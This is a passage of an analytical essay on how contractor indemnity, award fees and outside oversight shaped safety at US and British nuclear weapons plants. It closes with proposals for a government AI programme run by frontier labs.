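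Hassler found an important error in the subcommittee's account, which claimed that officials in Washington had undervalued the case while prosecutors in Denver pushed for more. The subcommittee had mistaken one of the Denver prosecutors for a Washington one. By January 1991, one of the two Denver prosecutors wanted a $20 million settlement and the other wanted $1 million. The second had remarked that it would be fairer for the government to pay Rockwell. The two Washington prosecutors wanted $4 million to $6 million. Hassler was defending his former colleagues, but the US attorney in Denver also testified that he could not recall any major disagreement with Washington in which his office had failed to get its way.

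The accusation that most alarmed people in Denver was that Rockwell had secretly burned waste at night after the Department ordered the Building 771 incinerator to shut down in December 1988. The lead FBI agent and the subcommittee believed it. After years of investigation, prosecutors concluded that Rockwell had not defied the order, and Hassler says that the lead EPA agent and the other main members of the prosecution team agreed. The grand jury, however, reported that Rockwell had burned hazardous waste there as late as 26 February 1989. Both findings could be true if the shutdown happened in stages, as the subcommittee believed.

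The raid did not immediately end self-regulation. In 1991 the Department refused to sign any agreement with the EPA that included penalties for breaking environmental law at Rocky Flats, and implied that EG&G would resign if they were included. The EPA's regional administrator would not sign without them, so the agency's deputy head in Washington took over the negotiations and signed an agreement with no penalties and no deadline for the plant to comply with the law. That August the Department's lawyer admitted in court that the plant was still storing hazardous waste illegally.

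## What changed when the contracts were reformed

By 1991 Congress and the Department of Energy had started to change the terms on which contractors ran the weapons plants. Over the next three decades they changed who checked the plants, what contractors earned their fees for, what one contractor had to achieve and what kind of organisation ran Los Alamos.

The reformed contracts kept cost reimbursement and the indemnity. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity supports nuclear safety. That claim is hard to test because the law has required the indemnity since 1988 in every contract that carries a risk of nuclear liability, so there are no weapons contractors without it to compare.

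### A safety board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988, nine months before the FBI searched Rocky Flats. The Board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the Department's roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities, which are spread across ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). GAO suggests that Congress made the Board independent of the Department because an internal overseer might sacrifice safety for output.

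The President appoints the Board's five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. The Board has about 110 staff, including resident inspectors at five sites, and publishes their weekly reports. It can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which it must publish for comment and the Secretary must answer in writing. But it can't write rules or fine anyone. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a senior Department official, quotes the law as calling the Secretary the "operator and regulator" of the plants. The Department therefore still regulates itself, but an outside body now examines its work and publishes what it finds.

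The Board can find problems before they cause an accident. In January 2024 it reported that Los Alamos had not analysed some possible accidents in moving radioactive material around the site, such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff. At a plutonium plant planned for Savannah River, it questioned the assumption that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation dose. A lawsuit or an award-fee rating would probably not have revealed these problems.

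However, the Board depends on the President for members and on the Department for information. Assessments in 2018 found it dysfunctional, mainly because its members did not get on. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The Spokesman-Review reported GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum the Board would lose its strongest tool, the power to make formal recommendations, and could offer only nonbinding advice.

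The law also requires the Department and its contractors to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access". But in the summer of 2026 the Board's chair told Congress that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, or operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). In the 1980s the Department similarly refused nearly every request by outside regulators to inspect Rocky Flats.

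### Fines on the government and its contractors

Before 1992, states could not fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste law. California pursued the University of California over violations between 1989 and 1993 at two laboratories the University ran for the Department, but the state had to call the money "administrative costs". The University paid just over $88,000, and the Department reimbursed it under the contract then in force, according to GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999).

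The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 let states punish the Department with fines, a power the Environmental Protection Agency had lacked at Rocky Flats. But the Department pays these fines with federal money, so they cost the contractor nothing unless the Department holds the contractor responsible. The fines also apply to hazardous waste, not to nuclear safety, which the Department continued to regulate.

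For nuclear safety, Congress relied on the civil penalties it had approved in 1988 instead of making contractors repay the indemnity. The Department did not start using the penalties until 1996 because it first had to turn its internal safety orders into enforceable rules.

According to GAO, the Department's penalty process starts when a contractor or someone else reports that the contractor may have broken a rule. The Department's enforcement office picks out the most serious cases, investigates them, may meet the contractor to check the facts, and assigns one of three severity levels. Level I covers violations that harmed people or had a high potential to. Level II covers significant carelessness that could lead to harm, and level III covers lesser problems that could become serious.

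The penalty depends on the violation's level. In 1999 a level I violation carried the full base amount of $110,000 per violation per day, so two lasting three days each would have started at $660,000. The Department could then adjust the penalty based on how promptly the contractor had reported and fixed the problem, and whether it had broken the rules before. After settling the penalty, the Department usually issued a press release.

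The system relied on contractors to report their own violations because the office had four investigators for about 2,000 facilities. Rewarding prompt reports made sense with so few staff, but a contractor could still decide it was safer not to report. In January 1999 the Department's inspector general found that the contractor at Oak Ridge had failed to identify and report some possible violations.

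From 1996 to 1998 the Department issued 33 notices of violation and assessed $1.8 million in penalties. The largest was $165,000, against Babcock & Wilcox at the Mound plant in Ohio, where workers received excessive radiation while changing filters. A Lockheed Martin company was fined $55,000 for disabling a system that shut down an Idaho reactor in an earthquake, and for preparing false records of safety work. The Department assessed no penalty at Sandia, where staff had restarted a research reactor without authorisation and records of the restart were destroyed.

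Penalties had averaged about $600,000 a year, while GAO's list of the main contractors shows almost $400 million in available fees for fiscal 1999 alone. Contractors therefore had little financial reason to worry about the penalties. GAO nevertheless considered the programme useful because it publicised violations, made contractors correct them, and used investigators who did not answer to the local offices that managed the contracts. GAO's evidence was about attention to safety, not whether accidents became less common.

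The rules also covered little of the work. The Department had proposed rules in eleven areas, but by 1999 it had finished only two, on radiation protection for workers and quality assurance. Training, maintenance and the reporting of accidents were still covered by Department orders, which it enforced through contracts. Its offices did not agree on which facilities the rules covered. Savannah River applied the quality rule to its closed reactors, but Hanford did not apply it to its own.

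#### The non-profit exemption

The 1988 law exempted seven laboratory operators from paying penalties, and the Department extended the exemption to all non-profit educational institutions in 1993. Congress had worried that universities, which received no fee, would have to risk their own assets and might leave. Exempt operators did not have to pay about $605,000 of the $1.8 million in penalties, roughly a third. The University of California accounted for most of this, including $313,125 in 1998 for two cases at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory.

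By 1999 all but one of the main non-profit operators could earn fees, so they had money to pay penalties. GAO also pointed out that the Secretary could limit a penalty to the size of the fee. The Department wanted to keep the exemption and extend it to every non-profit contractor, arguing that contract incentives worked better than penalties for them. In the year of those two cases, though, Livermore's operator received 96 per cent of its $6.4 million fee. GAO repeated its argument to Congress in 2001, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the exemption, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

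### Half the fee for safety

After the Rocky Flats raid, the Department decided that environment, safety and health must count for at least 51 per cent of an award-fee evaluation, compared with 20 to 30 per cent at Rocky Flats in fiscal 1988. In the U.S. Code's *Prohibition and report on bonuses to contractors operating defense nuclear facilities*, Congress also barred the Secretary from paying performance awards on contracts signed after 29 November 1989 without considering the contractor's compliance with safety and environmental law.

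Putting 51 per cent of the weight on safety would have reduced Rockwell's ratings only modestly, because officials were giving high safety scores to a plant that was breaking the law. In its last rated half-year, Rockwell scored 81 on safety, health and environment and, if the overall score was a simple weighted average, about 95 on everything else. The new weight would have lowered its total from 91.3 to about 88, or from "excellent" to "very good".

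Officials could also depart from the scores. In 1991, for example, the federal manager at Rocky Flats gave EG&G the first award under the new weights against the Award Fee Board's advice.

The half-weight does not appear to have applied to the laboratories. At Brookhaven in 1996, safety and health made up 7.5 per cent of the evaluation criteria. The Department kept rating the laboratory's safety and health good or excellent, even though radioactive tritium was leaking into an aquifer that supplied drinking water nearby. The Department eventually terminated the operator's contract. At Livermore in fiscal 1999, the most the University could lose for unsatisfactory safety was $252,000, about 4 per cent of its available fee.

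In March 1999 the Secretary of Energy ordered that a contractor's entire fee be at risk for poor safety performance. GAO noted that the Department of Energy might have to renegotiate existing contracts to do this. The Department's *Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives* (2001) proposed more objective standards for these fee cuts. Putting the whole fee at risk may be better than giving safety a fixed weight in the fee calculation, because good work elsewhere then can't make up for a serious accident.

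### Kaiser-Hill and the closure of Rocky Flats

Kaiser-Hill, a joint venture of two engineering firms, replaced EG&G at Rocky Flats in 1995 to clean up and close the site. In January 2000 the Department gave it a new contract worth about $4 billion to finish by December 2006. *The Rocky Flats Closure Contract*, by Dan and Sandlin, describes this as the Department's first major use of its contract reforms to close a large nuclear facility. Dan managed contracts at the site for the Department, and Sandlin for Kaiser-Hill.

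The government still reimbursed Kaiser-Hill's costs and indemnified the company, but calculated its fee differently. The two sides agreed a target cost, C*, and a target fee, F*. If the actual cost is C and the contractor's share of any saving is s, the fee is F* + s(C* − C), within an agreed minimum and maximum. With a share of 30 per cent, for example, saving $100 million would add $30 million to the fee. Officials can calculate this fee without rating the contractor's work.

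According to the copy of the contract on Law Insider, the target fee was $340 million, and there was an incentive for finishing early. The contract assumed funding of $657 million a year from fiscal 2001, and the Department could provide more money earlier in return for a $30 million cut in the target fee. The contractor's fee was therefore higher if funding came more slowly, a protection Rockwell did not have when the Department refused it money to store waste properly.

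| Date of figure | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | $35 billion to over $36 billion | After 60 to 70 years |
| Kaiser-Hill's own plan | About $7 billion | 2006 |
| February 2001 | $7.5 billion from 1995 to closure, plus $1.4 billion afterwards | December 2006, but unlikely |
| July 2006 | About $10 billion | Declared complete in October 2005 |

The 1994–95 figures come from a presentation held by the National Academies and from Government Executive's *Rocky Flats cleanup contract called model for future federal efforts* (2005). The 2001 estimate is from GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup*, which found that much of the hardest work remained. The last row is from GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006). The costs are in dollars of different years and cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

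At a Senate hearing in 2005, officials credited the financial incentives for this success. Vested Way (2023), a consultancy's teaching case, says that Kaiser-Hill finished 60 years early and $30 billion under budget. Both figures are measured against the mid-1990s estimate, but the National Academies presentation suggests that Kaiser-Hill had already begun planning a much faster and cheaper clean-up under its first contract. Savings that were already planned can't be attributed to the new fee. Compared with the 2001 forecast, Kaiser-Hill finished about 14 months early on a project that GAO had expected to run late. GAO also found that the project cost less than the Department and the contractor had expected five years earlier.

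Paying contractors for savings can also create problems. Under the first contract, the Department approved three Kaiser-Hill cost-reduction proposals, worth about $16 million, that did not meet its basic criteria. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the proposals were not innovative and generally returned no savings to the Department.

The contract may have worked well partly because it suited the job. Kaiser-Hill had to remove a hazard, so finishing sooner also ended the danger sooner, and outside regulators could check whether the site was clean. In a plutonium plant under pressure to produce, an incentive for speed would compete with safety.

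### New operators at Los Alamos and in Britain

The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, originally for no profit. In fiscal 1999 it could earn a fee of up to $8 million on a budget of $1.2 billion. In July 2004 the laboratory's director stopped nearly all work after a laser injured a student's eye and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The government cut the University's fee for that year by about two-thirds.

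The Department had already decided in 2003 to put the contract out to bid. In 2006 the contract went to Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit company in which the University was a partner. By 2014 the operator's maximum fee was $63 million, nearly eight times the 1999 figure.

Serious safety problems continued. In 2013 the director paused work in the main plutonium building because of weaknesses in the controls that prevent an accidental chain reaction. In February 2014 a waste drum packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and spread contamination. The company lost about 90 per cent of its possible fee for that year, and the Department later decided not to extend its contract. The large fee allowed officials to impose a larger penalty, but it had not prevented the failures.

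Triad, a non-profit partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle, took over in November 2018. A University executive said in Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win* that removing the "profit-seeking mindset" had been key to its place on the winning team. The University had also been part of the for-profit company, so it had a reason to favour this explanation.

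Dropping the profit motive did not end the complaints. The Los Alamos Study Group's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) Performance Evaluation & Measurement Plans* includes a news item reporting that officials cited frustrations with Los Alamos in their 2019 review. The Safety Board also criticised the laboratory's transport plans in 2024, when Triad was running it. But the switch was a weak test of whether ownership matters, because most of the workforce and buildings stayed the same and the University was involved throughout.

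Britain went further and took the company that ran its Atomic Weapons Establishment into full state ownership. The Establishment makes and maintains the country's warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. A consortium had run it under contract since 2000, and by the end its members were Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. The Ministry of Defence announced the change in November 2020 and completed it in mid-2021.

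The Ministry said that ending the commercial arrangements would make it more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent and give taxpayers better value. It also said the old arrangements had brought considerable benefits, and it did not present the change as a response to poor safety. An outside regulator had licensed the sites since 1997, long before the operator changed. The handover is therefore weak evidence on whether civil ownership makes a plant safer, but it does show that a government can take back a weapons programme from a contractor without closing it.

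### What the end of production hides

The Cold War ended just as the main reforms began. Plutonium work at Rocky Flats stopped in 1989, so EG&G earned the first award under the new safety weights while the plant was still trying to restart. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and turned from making new ones to maintaining those it had, as GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2011) explains. Any fall in accidents or pollution after 1989 might have happened without the reforms, because the plants were making much less.

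The reforms also overlapped, as the penalties, the Safety Board and the new award weights all began to affect the plants within a few years of one another. At Rocky Flats, Kaiser-Hill had a new fee, a new task and outside regulators, so its success doesn't show what the fee alone achieved.

Production is increasing again, so the last few years are a better test of whether the reforms hold up under production pressure. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) argues that the Department is weakening oversight to speed up weapons production, and says the White House has not nominated enough members to the Safety Board. The Association campaigns on nuclear weapons, and some of the decline in oversight has other explanations. For example, the Board was already short of members before the Covid pandemic.

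In August 2026 the Department announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and plants and cancelled four. It described this as a move from following procedures to being accountable for results. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in November objected that the changes removed standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. The Department had left that reporting, along with eight other areas, out of its enforceable rules in 1999. If the reporting requirement had been a rule, the Department would have had to give public notice and invite comment before changing it.

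The letter asked the Department's inspector general to investigate whether anyone had assessed the safety effects and whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new wording.

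## Whether the hybrid combines the worst incentives of state and firm

The senators' letter asked, in effect, whether contractors had helped to write the safety rules they work under. A similar suspicion applies to the hybrid as a whole, in which the state directs and funds a programme and a private body operates it. The charge is that this arrangement removes a restraint on each party. On this view, the firm still seeks profit but no longer has to pay for the harm it causes, as a private firm normally would. A government in a hurry may still cut corners and keep quiet about it, but it can now blame the firm, which it could not do if its own employees ran the plant.

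As stated, the charge is slightly too strong. The indemnity covers nuclear accidents but not crimes, as Rockwell's fine showed. Operators can also lose their fees or their contracts. At Rocky Flats, the firm blamed the state too.

### Critics and defenders

In testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002, Guttman, a critic of the Department of Energy's contracting, compared how three kinds of company would be treated if their wilful or reckless misconduct caused harm. Courts had indicated that a company licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission might owe punitive damages. Purchasing rules limited the indemnity of a Defense Department contractor that had acted wilfully. The indemnity of a Department of Energy contractor had no evident limit for such misconduct. The comparison is awkward for the Department of Energy, because the Defense Department also needs private firms to do dangerous work and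 has found firms willing to do it on stricter terms.

GAO criticised officials at Rocky Flats for rewarding production and playing down safety. Its criticism deserves more weight than most because GAO neither ran the plants nor campaigned against them. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, suspects that political connections protect contractors. It reports that the main corporate contractors' political committees had given about two-thirds of their donations to Republican candidates since at least the 1998 election, though this doesn't show that the contractors gained anything from the donations.

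The Department of Energy, which grants the indemnity, is also its main defender. The department told Congress in 2023 that no adequate alternative existed. In an earlier report, it had recommended keeping the cover broad and mandatory and not reducing the amount. It also wanted to keep its power to fine for-profit contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, so officials presumably didn't expect the indemnity alone to make contractors careful.

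Contractors have an even more direct stake. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), whose members include Westinghouse, says that the government's contractor-run nuclear work has had "a good safety record" and that the Act encourages private firms to take part. It also discloses that every member holds indemnified work and expects to seek more. Most of the benefits that Brown lists in the group's legislative history concern protecting the public, recruiting firms and keeping contracts uniform.

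The best evidence in defence of the hybrid comes from the National Research Council. To attract industrial bidders for the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, the government had raised the annual fees from less than $10 million each to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore. Some staff and former managers feared that the new operators would pursue the fee at the expense of science. The Council's committee asked for specific examples and received none. In 2013 it reported no evidence that pursuing award fees had biased the management of science, but warned that this could change if the fees rose too high.

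However, the committee studied the quality of research, not safety or production. It also relied heavily on people who worked for the contractors or supervised them. Senior officials told it that the award fee was not a significant motivator. If so, a large award fee may help recruit operators, but it can't do much to make them careful.

### An invented repair

An invented example helps separate the effects of profit, liability and urgency. Suppose a plant has a fault with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to its neighbours, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A repair would remove the risk, but it would cost $4 million and cut the year's output by a quarter.

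A solvent firm with no insurance would lose $3 million of profit on the missing output, bringing the cost of the repair to $7 million. It would make the repair, because its expected loss from the fault is $10 million. A firm with only $300 million of assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from the fault is $3 million and it would leave the fault alone.

Now suppose an indemnified contractor runs the plant for a fee of $12 million a year, with 80 per cent for output and 20 per cent for safety. Rocky Flats had a similar arrangement in 1988. The government pays for the repair and for any damages. The contractor loses a quarter of its output fee, or $2.4 million, if it makes the repair, and nothing if it doesn't.

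Under the 51 per cent weight that the Department later gave to safety, the output fee falls to $5.88 million, so repairing costs the contractor $1.47 million. Suppose also that officials who find the fault unrepaired withhold a quarter of the safety fee, which is $1.53 million. If the fault is sure to be found, the contractor does slightly better by repairing it. But if inspectors notice it only half the time, the expected loss from doing nothing is about $0.77 million, and the contractor does better to leave the fault unrepaired.

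| Who decides | Cost of repairing | Expected cost of not repairing | Repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, uninsured firm | $7m | $10m | Yes |
| Uninsured firm with $300m of assets | $7m | $3m | No |
| Indemnified contractor, 80% of fee for output | $2.4m | Nothing | No |
| Indemnified contractor, 51% for safety, inspectors always notice | $1.47m | $1.53m | Just |
| The same contractor, inspectors notice half the time | $1.47m | $0.77m | No |
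| State operator that counts all the harm | $4m plus the value it puts on the delay | $10m | Only if it values the delay below $6m |

The hybrid does worst when the government would accept the delay but the contractor would not. A state that values the delay at $2 million would make the repair if it ran the plant itself, but its contractor on the 80 per cent fee does not want to. The government could order the repair only if its officials knew about the fault. If they know and value the delay at more than $6 million, the fee encourages the contractor to skip a repair that the government would also skip.

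The size of the fee does not affect whether the contractor makes the repair. Let w be the share of the fee for safety, q the fraction of output lost to the repair, d the fraction of the safety fee that officials withhold if they notice the fault, and p the chance that they notice it. The contractor repairs if p × d × w is greater than q × (1 − w). The fee cancels out of this condition, so multiplying it by six, as happened at Los Alamos, does not change the contractor's choice. With the 51 per cent weight and the figures above, officials would have to notice the fault more than 96 per cent of the time. If they notice it half the time, more than two-thirds of the fee must be for safety.

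The indemnity affects whether the contractor repairs. Without it, the contractor on the 80 per cent fee would face an expected loss of 1 per cent of its assets, and it would repair if that exceeded $2.4 million, which requires assets of more than $240 million. A large manufacturer would therefore repair, but a company set up for one site probably would not unless its parents had to pay.

A partial reform might achieve very little. The 1988 Senate amendment would have let the government recover no more than the contractor's award fee. Here that would increase the contractor's incentive to repair by at most 1 per cent of $12 million, or $120,000 a year.

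The example leaves out the contractor's reputation and its hope of keeping the work. If an accident also cost it ten more years of fees, its expected loss from doing nothing would rise by $1.2 million a year. That would be enough to make the half-inspected contractor carry out the repair, but not the contractor that earns 80 per cent of its fee for output.

### What contract theory says about the fee

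An economic theory of jobs with several tasks suggests that the output fee is the weakest part of the arrangement. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention between output, which the employer can measure, and care of the employer's equipment, which it can't. The worker is paid β + αx, where β is a fixed wage, α is the bonus rate and x is measured output.

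If α is above zero, time spent on care costs the worker money, so the worker neglects it, whereas if α is zero the worker loses nothing by dividing the time as the employer asks. When the employer owns the equipment and needs both tasks done, the best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, assuming that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

Someone who owns the equipment bears the loss from neglecting it, so a strong bonus for output does less damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchise holders keep at least 90 per cent of their sales while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. A weapons contractor on an output fee is paid partly like a franchise holder but, like a manager, doesn't own the facility. On this argument, the problem comes from combining profit with state ownership, not from either alone.

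DuPont's fee of one dollar is close to what officials should pay under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The model also supports paying more for safety and less for output, as long as officials can judge safety. If they can't, all they can do is weaken the reward for output. It is also better in the model to give the easily measured work to one party and the rest to another. At a weapons plant, that might mean keeping maintenance or inspection away from the company whose fee depends on production.

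The case against cost reimbursement is mostly about waste. Tirole (2014), in his Nobel lecture *Market Failures and Public Policy*, writes the contractor's return as t = a − bC, where C is the cost, a is a fixed sum and b is the share of the cost the firm bears. The value of b is 0 under full reimbursement and 1 under a fixed price.

The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2014) describes the model that Tirole built with Jean-Jacques Laffont to choose how much of a firm's costs the government should reimburse. The government sees the final cost but can't tell whether a high one reflects a hard job or a lazy firm. If it reimburses everything, the firm has no reason to keep costs down. If it offers a fixed price generous enough for firms with high costs, those with low costs make large profits at public expense. For most firms, the best contract reimburses part of the cost.

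A low b helps safety because repairs then cost the contractor little or nothing. At 0.3, the $4 million repair would cost it $1.2 million, and even the fully inspected contractor would refuse. Tirole warns that strong incentives to cut costs also encourage a firm to skimp on quality, so the government must monitor it more closely. He advises against them where the firm might capture its regulator, so that the regulator comes to serve the firm. Laffont (1995), in *Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks*, shows how such incentives may conflict with safety care when a monopoly's work could do major environmental damage. Strong cost incentives would have been a bad idea at Rocky Flats, because the Department regulated its own plants and accepted ratings that Rockwell had drafted.

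### How race pressure reaches a contractor

The theory assumes that the employer wants care as well as output. In an arms race, the government may want output much more than care.

The National Academies describe the Cold War operating contracts as deliberately loose, so that the programme could respond quickly to international crises. The government described the work in very general terms and could tie the fee to making a set quantity of a product. Under such a contract, officials can pass their urgency on to the contractor in three ways without telling anyone to be careless.

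The schedule can discourage repairs, since a contractor that stopped a reactor for them might miss the year's production target. General Electric's request for longer cooling times at Hanford failed for this reason. The budget can discourage them less visibly, because an official who turns down a $4 million request may know little about the fault behind it. If the contractor in the example had to pay for the repair itself, it would lose $5.47 million by repairing and at most $1.53 million by waiting. Officials can also discourage repairs by giving output a larger share of the fee.

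Race pressure can also distort the incentives of a state operator or a solvent private firm. Suppose a rival tests a bomb and officials now value the quarter's output at $20 million. A state operator would compare $24 million with $10 million and refuse the repair. The private firm would also refuse if the government offered so much for rapid delivery that losing the output would cost the firm more than $6 million in profit.

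The hybrid differs in that the decision may never be made in one place. Officials set a target and a budget, the contractor works within them, and each can regard the risk as the other's responsibility. The indemnity removes one of the contractor's reasons to resist the pressure, though it doesn't create that pressure. DuPont described the dangers of Hanford at length while it was still negotiating its protection. A firm that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to keep warning of the dangers after the negotiations end.

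### Testing the charge against the plants

Rocky Flats is the strongest example of the hybrid combining the worst incentives of state and firm, because the fee and the budget both favoured production and officials relied on Rockwell to report on itself. Rockwell left fearing a criminal prosecution, whose costs the indemnity might not cover. Its departure supports both the critics' view that liability changes what firms do and the contractors' warning that it would make them leave.

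Hanford is evidence against part of the charge. DuPont had no profit motive and almost complete protection from loss, yet it built the spare fuel channels. Profit and contractor carelessness also don't explain the iodine releases of 1945 or the Green Run. The government wanted plutonium and intelligence quickly, and people living nearby didn't know what was happening.

Los Alamos had serious safety problems under both a non-profit university and a for-profit company, so removing the profit motive is not enough to make a laboratory safe. Kaiser-Hill had both an indemnity and a strong profit motive and closed Rocky Flats early, so the combination can work, though Kaiser-Hill's job was to remove a hazard, not to produce anything.

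The evidence from Savannah River is mixed. The Congressional Budget Office (2003) describes a Westinghouse company's contract there with up to $345 million in performance awards over six years. In March 2001 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned that these incentives could encourage the company to process radioactive waste at the expense of safety. The Department of Energy reviewed its own contract and disagreed. It added that its staff at the site had been right to cut the award for poor performance.

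In July 2002 another internal review found that the incentives mainly rewarded saving money, while the Department wanted to reduce risk and close old facilities faster. The Department then had the incentives rewritten. The two reviews addressed different questions, so they don't strictly conflict, but neither was independent, and the Budget Office did not audit the work. Supervision was at least much heavier than at Rocky Flats in the 1980s, with about 400 federal staff overseeing a workforce of about 13,000.

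The Budget Office also examined the space shuttle, which NASA owned and a private company, United Space Alliance, maintained and helped to operate. The company could earn nothing for cutting costs unless it exceeded safety expectations. If NASA held the company responsible for the loss of an orbiter or a life, the company lost all its fees for that six-month period.

The rule on costs is probably the more useful of the two, because it affects the company before anything goes wrong. In the invented example, a 1 per cent chance of an accident that forfeits half a year's fee amounts to an expected loss of $60,000 a year. The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 while the contract was in force. The Budget Office did not look into the cause, so the accident is weak evidence about the fee's effect. But a fee that depends on safety requires someone to check the work, and between 1989 and 1998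 NASA had cut mandatory government inspections before each launch from about 44,000 to about 8,500.

Ratings can matter beyond one year's award if an operator expects to lose the contract over a poor record. The trade publication Exchange Monitor described officials' evaluation of the company running Pantex and Y-12 in fiscal 2019 as "a sort of death by a thousand cuts", and reported that it listed concerns about safety at both plants, cybersecurity and the retention of technical staff.

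### Secrecy as the rival explanation

Secrecy alone could explain much of this history, regardless of the contracts. The solvent, uninsured firm in the example repairs the fault only because it expects to pay for the harm. If its neighbours might never find out, it compares the $7 million repair with $10 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, and it leaves the fault unrepaired if that chance is below 70 per cent. Secrecy can therefore weaken liability much as an indemnity does.

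The history of claims fits this explanation, because payments under the indemnity stayed tiny until the plants' neighbours learned enough to sue.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation of what happened at Rocky Flats in the 1980s, because outside regulators and some of the Department's own staff knew enough to object. They either lacked the power to stop the work or chose not to use it.

The effects of secrecy and contractor operation are hard to measure separately, because the two went together at nearly all the American weapons plants. Brookhaven comes closest to a case of contractor operation without secrecy, since a non-profit body ran it for the government and most of its research was open. Officials there still gave the laboratory high safety ratings while tritium leaked into the groundwater.

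## Proposals for a government AI programme run by private labs

Since 2024 several people have proposed that the United States build its most advanced AI much as it built the atomic bomb, with the government directing the work and private companies doing it. The companies would be frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nearly all the proposals mention the Manhattan Project, but hardly any would copy its government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement.

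### The Energy Department as host

The proposal closest to the weapons-plant model comes from Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy who later ran a uranium enrichment company. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, he wrote in 2024 that simply copying the Manhattan Project would not work for AI. Private companies hold most of the intellectual property and make most of the investment, so governments can no longer hope to monopolise the technology.

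He thinks the institutions that grew out of the Manhattan Project could still help. Contractors run 17 national laboratories for the Department of Energy under federal supervision, "at least theoretically", as he puts it. These laboratories could offer AI companies three of the world's fastest supercomputers, people who know how to guard secrets, and expertise in supplying electricity, which he considers perhaps the worst bottleneck.

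The AI companies would remain competitors. Poneman's example is Idaho National Laboratory, which helps rival firms develop new reactors and uses separate teams to keep each firm's information confidential. An AI company would similarly be a customer of a GOCO laboratory, keeping its own models but not running the site.

Poneman points out that the Department has traditionally developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now plan new AI chips every year. A government that tried to own the best machines might therefore struggle to keep up.

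He counts the laboratories' long experience of secrecy as an advantage, but at Rocky Flats secrecy also helped the Department keep inspectors out. He wants a comprehensive AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That Act let the government set the safety rules for its own plants, so Congress would need to change that provision before copying the Act.

### Projects that private investors would help fund

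The founders of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works on AI and national security, offer a more ambitious plan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses how the United States might build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data centre builders.

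Harris and Harris conclude that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee the project, but most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run it well from day to day. In 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission gave Congress a similar reason for using contractors. Harris and Harris would limit the Department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the chain of command, and have the frontier labs provide the technical expertise.

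The biggest difference between their plan and the weapons plants is who pays. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and thought the project would cost significantly more than that each year. They doubt that Congress would approve such a sum without a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, which would probably come too late. Private investors would therefore pay to make the AI more capable, and would share the profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which Harris and Harris think investors have little reason to fund.

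Under this plan the investors would profit from output, whereas DuPont's one-dollar fee gave it no financial reason to hurry. But a separate government budget for safety might avoid one problem at Rocky Flats, where safety and production competed for the same money.

Harris and Harris also heard repeatedly that the labs' policy teams and executives filter what officials learn. Harris and Harris want officials to speak directly to engineers and whistleblowers to have legal protection. Rocky Flats supports this advice, because officials there relied on what Rockwell told them.

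Harris and Harris's claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab is harder to assess. They cite some public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they blacked out parts of the report.

Harris and Harris would build new data centres far from cities, partly so that an attack would harm fewer people. Hanford's planners looked for an empty site for a similar reason. Harris and Harris use "ownership" to mean which department should be in charge, so they leave open who would own the buildings.

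Much of the interest in such projects dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In "IV. The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

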